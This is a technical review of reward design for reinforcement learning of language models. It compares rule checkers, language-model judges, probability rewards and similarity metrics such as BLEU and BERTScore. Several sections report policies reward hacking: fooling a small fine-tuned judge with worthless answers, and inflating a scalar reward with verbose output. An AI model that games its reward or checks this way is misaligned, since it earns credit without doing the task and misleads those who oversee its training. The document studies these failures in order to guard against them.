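Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first measured how often rules misjudge mathematics answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four reinforcement learning datasets and collected 8,000 responses from language models. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people who checked 1,000 examples.

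This study is the source of the figures for rules on mathematics in Gupta and Joshi's review, a precision of about 99% or more and an average recall of 86% to 93%. The figures cover three rule checkers, tested on answers from a strong model with 32 billion parameters. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, had the lowest recall and accepted only 78% of correct answers on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1. Math-verify, which Huang and colleagues later used in training, had the highest recall, with 88% on Skywork-OR1. Typical false negatives included an answer of 45° when the reference was $\pi/4$, the same angle in radians.

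Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, apparently because they solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated. It was lower still outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, math-verify recognised only 47% of correct answers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that another rule checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong, and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it cannot be compared with the recall figures above. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language. For example, the checker rejected the answer "stopped" when the reference was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often".

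Such errors do more harm in GRPO than their average rate suggests. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, the policy wrote eight responses to each question. Early in training, the rule marked all eight wrong for about half the questions, while the language models labeled all eight wrong for only 35%. When all eight rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the question, even if some of its responses were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a rule's errors on responses to the same question, although differences in difficulty between questions may explain some of it.

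### Adding a judge to the rule

A hybrid reward runs the rule first and asks a judge only about the answers that the rule rejects. If the rule misses a share $m$ of correct answers and the judge recovers a share $q$ of those, then

$$\text{recall} = 1 - m(1-q)$$

On the DeepScaleR dataset, the rule-based checker math-verify missed 6.5% of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, recovered half of them. Huang and colleagues measured the combined recall at 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. Used alone, the judge recognised only 77.4% of correct answers because it often rejected easy ones that the rule-based checker accepted.

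Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either the rule alone or a hybrid of the rule and one of several judges. The first two results columns below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, after training on DeepScaleR or Skywork-OR1. The last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after training on WebInstruct-Verified. Precision and recall are for the judge's verdicts on answers the rule had rejected, averaged over the four mathematics datasets.

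| Reward | Judge's precision / recall | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule + untrained 1.5B judge | 0.68 / 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule + general-verifier (1.5B, fine-tuned) | 0.90 / 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule + R1-Distill-Verifier (1.5B, fine-tuned) | 0.73 / 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

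Adding the untrained judge raised the DeepScaleR result by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. Longer training with the rule alone did not close the gap. But each setting appears to have been run only once, and nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from two of the six benchmarks, one of which, AIME 2024, has 30 problems. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the 3.6-point lead in the last column amounts to about seven questions.

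The improvement on DeepScaleR is also larger than the theory of random errors predicts. The judge raised recall by 3.3 points and did not reduce false positives, so $J$ rose by at most 0.033, which should barely affect the speed of learning. One explanation is that the rule's errors are concentrated on particular questions. If the rule cannot parse a question's reference answer, it may reject every correct response to that question. By accepting those responses, the judge would let the policy learn from questions it otherwise could not. But these are single runs, so luck could account for some of the difference.

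### How the policy came to fool a judge

R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of the untrained judge in the table. Huang and colleagues sampled a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 questions and had GPT-4o label them. They then trained the small judge on about 20,000 of its own written judgements that matched GPT-4o's verdicts. Fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision and recall across the four datasets. On DeepScaleR itself, recall on rejected answers rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but precision stayed at about 0.7.

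During training, the researchers regularly sampled responses to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o score them too, as a stand-in for the true reward. With R1-Distill-Verifier in the hybrid, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score for about 450 steps on DeepScaleR. The training reward then jumped while GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was being rewarded for worthless answers. The 55.6 in the table is from the run's best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse.

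The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. Nobody had planted these errors, but they had the same effect as the exploitable false positives in the arithmetic experiments. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, even GPT-4o accepted answers without content 14.6% of the time on average. Retraining a judge on incomplete answers labelled as wrong nearly eliminated such errors, though only in offline tests.

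The rule offered no protection, because in a hybrid the judge scores every answer the rule rejects, including almost all the wrong ones. The rule therefore reduces false negatives and computation, but the policy still earns full reward for any false positive it can trigger in the judge.

#### Whether written reasoning was to blame

Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge is easier to fool if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because text in an answer can influence that reasoning and lead to the wrong verdict. They also argue that training a model only to separate correct answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant features.

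To test this, they ran the hybrid with xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned judge that gives a verdict without reasoning. The training reward never differed from the oracle's by more than 0.004, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid with the untrained judge. In a separate robustness test, xVerify was much harder to fool than the small judges that wrote out their reasoning.

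However, the comparison covers only four judges. Three of them wrote out their reasoning, and the policy exploited only one of those three. General-verifier writes out its reasoning, had been fine-tuned and did poorly in the robustness test, but Huang and colleagues report no reward hacking with it on any of the three datasets. If exactly one of the four judges was going to be exploited, and each was equally likely, there was a 75% chance that it would not be xVerify.

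XVerify-3B also has twice as many parameters as the other judges and learned from different data. R1-Distill-Verifier learned from a capable model's attempts to solve problems, so its training data may have contained few worthless answers of the kind the policy later produced. Even the comparison with its untrained version is confounded, because only the fine-tuned judge received the original question in its prompt. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the untrained judge's flaws, but these runs cannot confirm that.

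Xu and colleagues made a closer comparison by fine-tuning two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, one that wrote an analysis before its verdict and one that gave only a verdict. Both led to policies of similar quality, so the written analysis did no visible harm. However, their settings imply only about 470 training steps, and a longer run might have revealed slower exploitation of the judge. Training took 53.7 hours with the judge that wrote an analysis and 18.7 hours with the other.

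### A small judge that gives only a verdict

The faster of these judges is TinyV. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 answers, half of them correct, and used it only when Prime Verifier rejected an answer. It added about 6% to the time for each training step. They compared it with the rule alone on two policies:

| Policy | Reward | Hard-to-check answers | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
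| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule + TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule + TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points come largely from the first benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are often misjudged by rules. Without it, the gains shrink to 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because the researchers chose ones on which the rule had rejected correct answers. But they graded the three standard benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which may have missed some correct answers from both policies. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study does not report TinyV's own false-positive rate.

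Other results in Gupta and Joshi's review suggest that a more accurate checker brings only a modest improvement. In one study, xVerify was far more accurate than math-verify as a classifier but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another group sent about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small judge, estimated the false-negative rate from its verdicts, and used that estimate to correct the policy's updates. The corrections they tried gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule.

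### Longer answers in many subjects

The case for a judge is stronger when the reference answer is a sentence or a paragraph. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* trained Qwen2.5-7B on two large collections of Chinese exam questions, translated into English. One covers school mathematics, with reference answers that average 34 to 54 words depending on the level. The other covers at least 48 college subjects, with questions the researchers converted from multiple choice to free text. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the college questions have a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

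The study compared two rules with two judges. One rule accepted any response that contained the reference answer, and the other gave a graded reward for words shared with the reference. The larger judge was Qwen2.5-72B, used without further training. The smaller was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger one's verdicts on 160,000 outputs from an earlier training run. Both judges saw only the last step of a response and gave a verdict without reasoning.

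For each judge, the researchers tried both the verdict itself and a graded version based on the verdict's probability as the reward. In the graded version, a positive verdict with a probability of 0.9 earned 0.9, and a negative verdict with a probability of 0.7 earned 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. They repeated every comparison with three training algorithms, and the figures here are the percent correct averaged over the three.

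| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule: contains the reference | 57.4 | 25.2 |
| Rule: shared words | 44.2 | 19.4 |
| 72B judge, verdict | 62.0 | 28.4 |
| 72B judge, probability | 62.0 | 29.9 |
| 7B judge, verdict | 62.5 | 28.2 |
| 7B judge, probability | 62.1 | 30.1 |

The judges beat the better rule by about 3 to 5 points. Training mattered for the small judge. In a mathematics comparison, a policy trained with an ordinary 7B model as the judge scored 58.8%, while one trained with the 72B judge scored 62.7%. The small judge's training data came from a policy's own outputs, which may have helped because these include the strange formatting and half-finished answers that appear during policy training.

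Graded rewards made almost no difference in mathematics, probably because the judges were nearly certain of their verdicts. In the college subjects, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.9, depending on the judge and algorithm. Four of the six comparisons showed gains. Both losses occurred with the same algorithm, so the benefit may depend on how the algorithm uses the rewards.

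The gap between rule and judge widened with more data. On college subjects, as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy trained with the 7B judge improved from 30.8% to 35.0%, while the policy trained with the "contains" rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. In mathematics, the policy trained with the rule peaked at 63.1% and then dropped to 51.7%. The researchers present this as evidence that judges scale better. But a policy can exploit this rule by listing many answers, as in the journey example, which would cause the same kind of decline. The study does not identify the cause, and a more careful rule might have performed better.

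Qwen2.5-72B provided one of the rewards and was the teacher model for the smaller judge, and it also graded the final tests. A policy that had learned to exploit Qwen's errors would therefore have had inflated test scores, an advantage that policies trained with rule-based rewards did not have. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with Qwen's (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.86).

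### Using the probability of the reference answer

Two other methods work without a rule or a judge. After the policy writes its reasoning, they replace its final answer with the reference answer and reward the reasoning according to how probable it makes that reference.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning and $y^*$ for the reference, the reward is

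$$r(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the reference answer is "3 hours" and, after some reasoning, the policy would write it with a probability of 0.6. An exact-match rule would give 60% of the policy's sampled answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.6. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The expected reward is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the updates less noisy.

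VeriFree also shares exact match's main weakness, which is that it gives no credit for correct answers worded differently from the reference. If the policy would write the reference answer with a probability of 0.6 and the equivalent "180 minutes" with a probability of 0.35, its reasoning leads to a correct answer 95% of the time but receives a reward of only 0.6. Zhou and colleagues trained only on references shorter than seven tokens to improve the data's quality and reduce its size. In a separate experiment, adding equivalent answers to the training data helped slightly.

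The VeriFree paper compares its method with general-verifier, the judge that had done well in Huang and colleagues' runs. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, VeriFree scored 67.2% and the judge 65.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With the 1.7B version, VeriFree scored 46.9% and the judge 47.0%. On SuperGPQA, a harder test, VeriFree led by 0.3 to 0.9 points at all three model sizes. Both tests are multiple choice, so they show little about how well the policies write free-form answers. VeriFree needs no second model in memory, and it scores the reference answer in one pass through the policy, without generating text.

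*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average probability of the reference's tokens as the reward, instead of the probability of the whole reference. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. The average is less sensitive to one unexpected word, such as a synonym, but it can also be high when the decisive word is very unlikely. In this example, the policy would almost never write the reference itself, yet the reward is above 0.5.

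Yu and colleagues also subtract the average probability that the policy gives the reference answer without reasoning, and set negative results to zero. Because the subtracted amount is the same for every response to a question, it cancels out under GRPO, except where a result would have been negative.

They tested the policies on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, their probability reward averaged 53.6, a rule averaged 52.6, and their own run of VeriFree averaged 49.4. General-Reasoner, which another group had trained with general-verifier as the judge, averaged 52.0. The judge had no advantage over the rule in this comparison, though General-Reasoner and the rule-trained model differed in more than their reward. The probability reward also beat the rule with Llama-3.1-8B (42.3 to 38.5) and Gemma-2-2B (26.0 to 25.3). These two results are useful because they come from models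 outside the Qwen family, and Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

Probability rewards may also separate correct from wrong answers better than a weak judge does. Gupta and Joshi report a test of how often each scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. On general questions, Yu and colleagues' reward scored about 90%, a judge 69% and a rule 61%. Under either probability method, a worthless final answer cannot earn a reward because the reference answer replaces it, but correct paraphrases can still receive too little credit.

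### Choosing between a rule and a judge

For short numerical or symbolic answers, a well-configured rule is a sensible starting point. It accepts few wrong answers, and adding a judge improved TinyV's policies only a little on standard benchmarks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong judge mattered most when answers were hard to check. Before adding a judge, developers should look at a sample of the rule's rejections, because changing the answer format or the checker's settings can fix some of them.

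The hybrid is the better choice if many of the rejected answers are correct. This happens in general science, where math-verify missed more than half of the correct answers, and in mathematics questions whose reference answers contain words or unusual notation. A judge that gives only a verdict uses less compute, and the evidence so far gives no reason to expect that it trains worse policies. It is uncertain whether such a judge is also harder to exploit.

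When the reference answer is a sentence or longer, a judge can replace the rule if it is accurate on this kind of answer. The small VerifyBench training experiment suggested that a weak judge may do more harm than good. A probability reward is worth trying when reference answers are short and have one natural wording, particularly if no good judge is available or memory is limited.

Any training run that uses a judge needs a second, independent scorer to check a regular sample of the policy's outputs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used written criteria in place of reference answers, found that a stronger judge reduces the risk of reward hacking but does not remove it. The checks have to continue throughout training, because R1-Distill-Verifier worked normally on DeepScaleR for about 450 steps before its reward diverged from the oracle's.

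## Training runs with open-ended answers: word overlap and embeddings against learned judges

The training questions so far had answers that a rule or a judge could mark right or wrong. For an essay, a summary or an explanation, a reference is only one of many good answers. A developer can still reward the policy for resembling the reference, measured by word overlap or embeddings, which takes almost no compute, or can use a learned scorer. Several groups have trained copies of the same policy with each kind of reward. The learned scorers usually produced better policies, but similarity rewards came close in some runs, and the quality of the references explains part of the difference.

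### What similarity to a reference misses

Besides BERTScore, researchers use two older measures that count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, takes the shares $p_1$ to $p_4$ of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

The factor BP lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $\ell$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is $2\ell/(m+n)$.

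Suppose the reference is "The drug is safe for children under five". These scores follow from the formula:

| Output | Agrees with the reference? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe for children under five | no | 0.94 |
| The drug is safe for children under nine | no | 0.88 |
| Children of four and below can take it safely | yes | 0.12 |

Word overlap is even less sensitive to a single error in a longer text. A copy of a 200-word reference with one "not" added still scores 0.998. Embeddings recognise more paraphrases, but they can miss the same errors, as in the "not 3 hours" example.

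Word overlap also doesn't measure how an output connects the things it names. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tried it as a reward for medical reasoning. This reward encouraged the policy to mention the right clinical terms whether or not the links between them were valid, and it worked less well than a reward based on paths through a database of medical facts.

Good answers can differ in content as well as wording. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used BERTScore to compare human reviews with one another and reported scores of only about 12 to 18, where 100 is a perfect match. A policy rewarded for matching one reviewer would get little credit for sound points that another reviewer raised.

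Similarity can still work as a reward if the better outputs in a GRPO group tend to be closer to the reference.

### When the references are weaker than the policy

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on four rewards. These were ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a scalar reward model with 3 billion parameters that scores outputs without a reference, and the researchers' own PrefBERT. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, scores an output against a reference, and was trained on 19,000 answers with quality ratings. None of these rewards is a generative judge, so the comparison shows only what a learned score adds to similarity measures.

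The prompts came from Reddit questions, general instructions and a set of long documents. GPT-4 graded the policies' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also graded a sample of the 3B models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Reward | 1.5B, GPT-4 grade | 3B, GPT-4 grade | 3B, human grade | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
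| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Scalar reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| (imitating the references) | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

By GPT-4's grades, both similarity rewards made the policies worse, and the smaller policy much worse. This may be because the rewards pushed the policies towards the references, and models fine-tuned to imitate those references (last row) got far lower grades than the untrained models. The grade of the 1.5B policy trained on BERTScore fell most on the Reddit questions, from 3.61 to 2.34, and imitation scored only 2.18 there. On the general instructions, where imitation did better, the BERTScore policy lost only 0.39 points.

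PrefBERT used the same references and still improved both policies, so a learned scorer can get useful information from a mediocre reference. Li and colleagues offer another explanation for why ROUGE-L and BERTScore failed. These rewards rose very little during training and may have given too weak a signal. Because GRPO rescales rewards, a narrow range would do harm only if the small differences between outputs were mostly noise.

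GPT-4 ranked the 3B policy trained with the scalar reward model first, but human graders ranked it second to last. The policy had learned to hack the reward by writing at length, which GPT-4's grades alone would not have revealed. Its answers reached the limit of 1,024 tokens by step 60, and the human graders found them verbose.

People rated the two similarity-trained policies slightly higher than the untrained model. The published percentages of good ratings are consistent with about 80 ratings per model, which is too few to establish differences of 0.02 or 0.10 points. PrefBERT's reported average human rating of 3.36 also seems wrong, because its scores on the three sets of prompts are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. The true average must be at least 3.5, so PrefBERT's lead may be larger than the table shows.

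### Giving the reference to a judge

A judge can use a reference answer without simply rewarding similarity to it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much references improve the judgments of 11 open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to choose the better answer in each of 1,385 pairs that people had labelled. GPT-4o wrote the references.

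Without a reference answer, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time on average. With two earlier prompts that supplied a reference but gave little guidance on how to use it, agreement was 74.0% and 74.8%. It rose to 79.1% with a prompt instructing the judges to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matched it, and mark down extra material. When the judges only had to choose the answer more similar to the reference, agreement was 77.7%. Similarity to a reference, as assessed by a language model, is therefore a reasonable guide to quality.

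Weaker judges gained most from the reference, presumably because it supplies knowledge that a strong judge already has. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B fell by 0.9 points.

#### The same references as a source of rewards

Shi and colleagues then compared judges with ROUGE and BERTScore in training. They first fine-tuned two models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new answers per instruction, and a scorer picked the best and the worst. The model was trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The judge was a copy of the same fine-tuned model and gave only its choice, without reasons.

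The figures below are scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's.

| Scorer that picked the pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (after imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
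| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Here the similarity measures improved every result, probably because DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than either policy. The judge with a reference still beat the better similarity measure by 5.7 to 14.7 points, and did about as well as a scalar model trained on preference data. For Llama on Arena-Hard, the judge without a reference was hardly ahead of BERTScore, so most of the lead there came from the reference.

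References helped most on coding and mathematics, and they helped the Qwen model less on creative tasks. Weaker references, written by GPT-4o mini, gave uneven results. Adding them raised the Llama policy's AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points but its Arena-Hard score by 16.6 points.

These results have two limits. GPT-4 Turbo graded AlpacaEval and GPT-4o graded Arena-Hard, and no human readers evaluated the trained policies. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but language models may share other biases that favour a policy trained on a language model's scores. DPO is also a less demanding test of a scorer than GRPO, because all the scoring happens before training begins and the policy cannot exploit new scoring errors as it trains.

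### Whether the content improved

General quality grades don't show whether a reward improved the content or only the style. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two better. A language model reads a text of up to 64 tokens, and a second model has to reconstruct it from the first model's internal numerical state. The original text is therefore a true reference, and any invented name or date is an error. In one source text, Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony on March 9, 2002. A reconstruction with a different host or date could read just as well and still be wrong.

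To score a reconstruction, Qwen3-32B answered two questions, one about the gist and one about a detail, using only that reconstruction. The same model then graded each answer against the original text, with instructions to give zero for a wrong name, date or place. The researchers used either these grades or BERTScore to choose a better and a worse reconstruction from eight, then trained on the pairs with DPO.

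| Preferred the reconstruction with the higher | Gist | Detail | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.424 |
| BERTScore | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.423 |
| Judge's gist grade | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.348 |
| Judge's detail grade | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.364 |

It is safer to conclude that training on BERTScore had no effect on content. Content got slightly worse, but the drop in gist was smaller than the variation Zhao and colleagues found between random seeds in their main setting. The training did not raise BERTScore either. Training on the judge's grades improved both measures of content while BERTScore fell, so a reconstruction could become more informative even as it became less similar to its source.

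Qwen3-32B both supplied the reward and graded the results, which probably inflates the scores of the judge-based rewards. A partial check used other texts and graders. After four rounds of training on a mixture of judge grades and a rule that matched names and numbers, the score GPT-4.1 mini gave for recovering the intent of harmful requests rose from 0.64 to 0.77. But on summaries of patient notes, the share of reconstructions with the right sex, as measured by simple rules, fell from 0.96 to 0.70, and the share with roughly the right age fell from 0.49 to 0.27. The judge's questions rarely concerned sex or age, and training on a judge's grades can improve the content its questions cover while other content gets worse.

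### Where cheap similarity did well

The main evidence for word overlap comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The paper used about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, along with references written by stronger models. With five references, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time. Two scalar reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters matched them 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper also gives 75.6% for the larger one), and always choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time.

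The quality of the references mattered here too. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, which was lower than choosing answers by length. References much longer than the answers also reduced agreement, because unmatched words outweighed the useful ones. BLEU did poorly in mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can be written very differently.

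BLEU rewards some correct facts because they appear in both the answer and the reference. For a question about the world population in 2000, the preferred answer scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred one contained the figure 6.1 from the reference.

Chang and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO on 5,000 prompts. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, later ran a similar comparison starting from the same Qwen2.5 base models. They added a generative judge, GPT-4o mini, which checked each output against a list of criteria. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, so their scores are comparable only within a column.

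| Reward | Chang and colleagues, 3B | Chang and colleagues, 7B | Jiang and colleagues, 3B | Jiang and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 30.1 | 34.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| (imitating the references) | 32.2 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| BLEU | 33.8 | 44.6 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Scalar reward model | 36.2 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini judge | – | – | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Keyword and style checks | – | – | 31.1 | 39.8 |

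In the first study, BLEU beat imitation and came within 1.3 to 2.4 points of the scalar reward model. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception: imitation beat both, and BLEU scored slightly higher than the scalar model, at 32.2 against 31.6. In the second study, BLEU scored well below imitation. The choice of prompts may explain why the studies disagree. Chang and colleagues drew mostly on writing tasks, where BLEU had agreed well with human judgments, and kept the prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. Jiang and colleagues sampled 10,000 prompts at random from a broader collection.

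Language models graded most of these benchmarks, but both studies also include another check. Two of the BLEUBERI researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B policies. One rated the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good as the scalar-trained policy's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator may have preferred the scalar-trained policy overall. The results suggest that the two policies are roughly equal.

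One benchmark in the later study, IFEval, uses code to check whether answers obey explicit instructions. The 3B policy scored 29.2% on it after training on BLEU, 32.8% with the scalar model, 35.4% with the judge and 37.7% with the keyword and style checks. The 7B policies finished in the same order, so BLEU's weakness in this study appears even when no language model grades the answers.

#### Checks taken from the reference in advance

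The best reward in that comparison also took little compute. Before training, GPT-4o mini listed the key points in each reference and picked out the keywords that expressed them, which made up about 15% of the text. It also wrote small programs to check features such as length and formatting. For each key point, the content score is the length of the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, divided by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more.

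If the reference contains "vaccine", "dose" and "fever" in that order, an output with only "vaccine" and "fever" scores ⅔. Repeating all three words twice scores 3/6, so stuffing the output with keywords lowers the score. The policy can phrase the rest of the output freely, which may be why this check worked better than BLEU. But an output that used the right keywords to deny what the reference asserts would still get full marks.

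#### An embedding reward for explanations

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, found an embedding reward at least as good as a judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Italian medical school entrance exams and explain its answers. Tutors had written a reference explanation for every question. An embedding model with 600 million parameters turned both explanations into vectors, and the reward was

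$$R = 4\,\big[\cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{output}}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{reference}}) - \cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{output}}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{average}})\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_{\text{average}}$ is the average vector of a random sample of texts from the dataset. The researchers subtracted the second term because all explanations had high cosine similarity to one another. Unlike the fixed baseline in BERTScore, this term varies from output to output, so GRPO does not cancel it and the formula penalises generic explanations. For example, an explanation with a similarity of 0.85 to the reference and 0.80 to the average gets a reward of 0.20. One with similarities of 0.82 and 0.70 gets 0.48, although it is further from the reference.

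In separate runs, ROUGE-L or a language model judge replaced the embedding reward. Accuracy on logic, mathematics and physics questions was 58.1% with embeddings and 58.0% with either alternative. These similar scores are weak evidence about how the three rewards compare, because every run also gave a full point for the correct final answer.

The explanations differed more. Three language models, with no human graders, compared them in pairs, and the results gave each policy an Elo rating, the system used in chess. The embedding policy scored 1554, the ROUGE policy 1507 and the judge-trained policy 1481, about the same as the model before GRPO (1485). By the usual Elo formula, the embedding policy would win about 57% of comparisons with the ROUGE policy and 60% with the judge-trained one. The judge-trained policy's results also varied more between runs.

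The task suited an embedding reward unusually well because the references were good, each explanation had a narrow subject, and a rule already checked the most important fact. Judges can also fail badly as rewards. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a policy trained on open-ended science questions earned high average rewards from a generative judge while its performance declined.

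### Cost per scored output

GRPO may score hundreds of thousands of outputs in one run, so small differences in cost add up. The studies used different hardware and policies, but the amount of work per output is comparable:

| Scorer | Size of the scoring model | Work for each output |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | none | counting word sequences |
| Keyword and style checks | none during training | text matching and short programs |
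| PrefBERT | 150 million parameters | one pass over reference and output |
| Embedding reward | 600 million | one pass over the output |
| Scalar reward model | 3 or 8 billion | one pass over prompt and output |
| Pairwise judge, choice only | 7 or 8 billion | four readings, with a few words written each time |

Chang and colleagues found BLEU up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Jiang and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.71% for their checks compared with training on random rewards, not counting the preparation by GPT-4o mini. In the method of Shi and colleagues, a judge compares every pair among five answers. This takes ten judgements per instruction, so 60,000 instructions require 600,000. A judge that writes reasons takes even longer, as the training times for the two versions of the TinyV judge showed.

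Good references add little to the total cost. DeepSeek-V3 generated 60,000 of them for about $40, or less than a tenth of a cent each, and each reference can be reused for every output to the same prompt. References from human experts would cost far more.

A reward can also slow training by changing what the policy writes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training the 3B policy took 10 hours longer with the scalar reward model than with the other rewards, because the policy's answers became so long.

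Some developers now use learned judges only for what similarity scores capture poorly. For questions about medical images, *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) scores the short final answer by word overlap and BERTScore and uses GPT-5 mini to judge the reasoning steps. For clinical questions, *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) gives a weight of 0.6 to a small judge, Phi-3-mini, and 0.3 to the overlap between the medical concepts in the output and those in the reference. Matching concepts instead of words lets two names for the same disease count as equal. The researchers expect this measure to be harder to exploit by padding or hedging than a learned reward model, but they have not yet tested it against deliberate attempts to exploit it.

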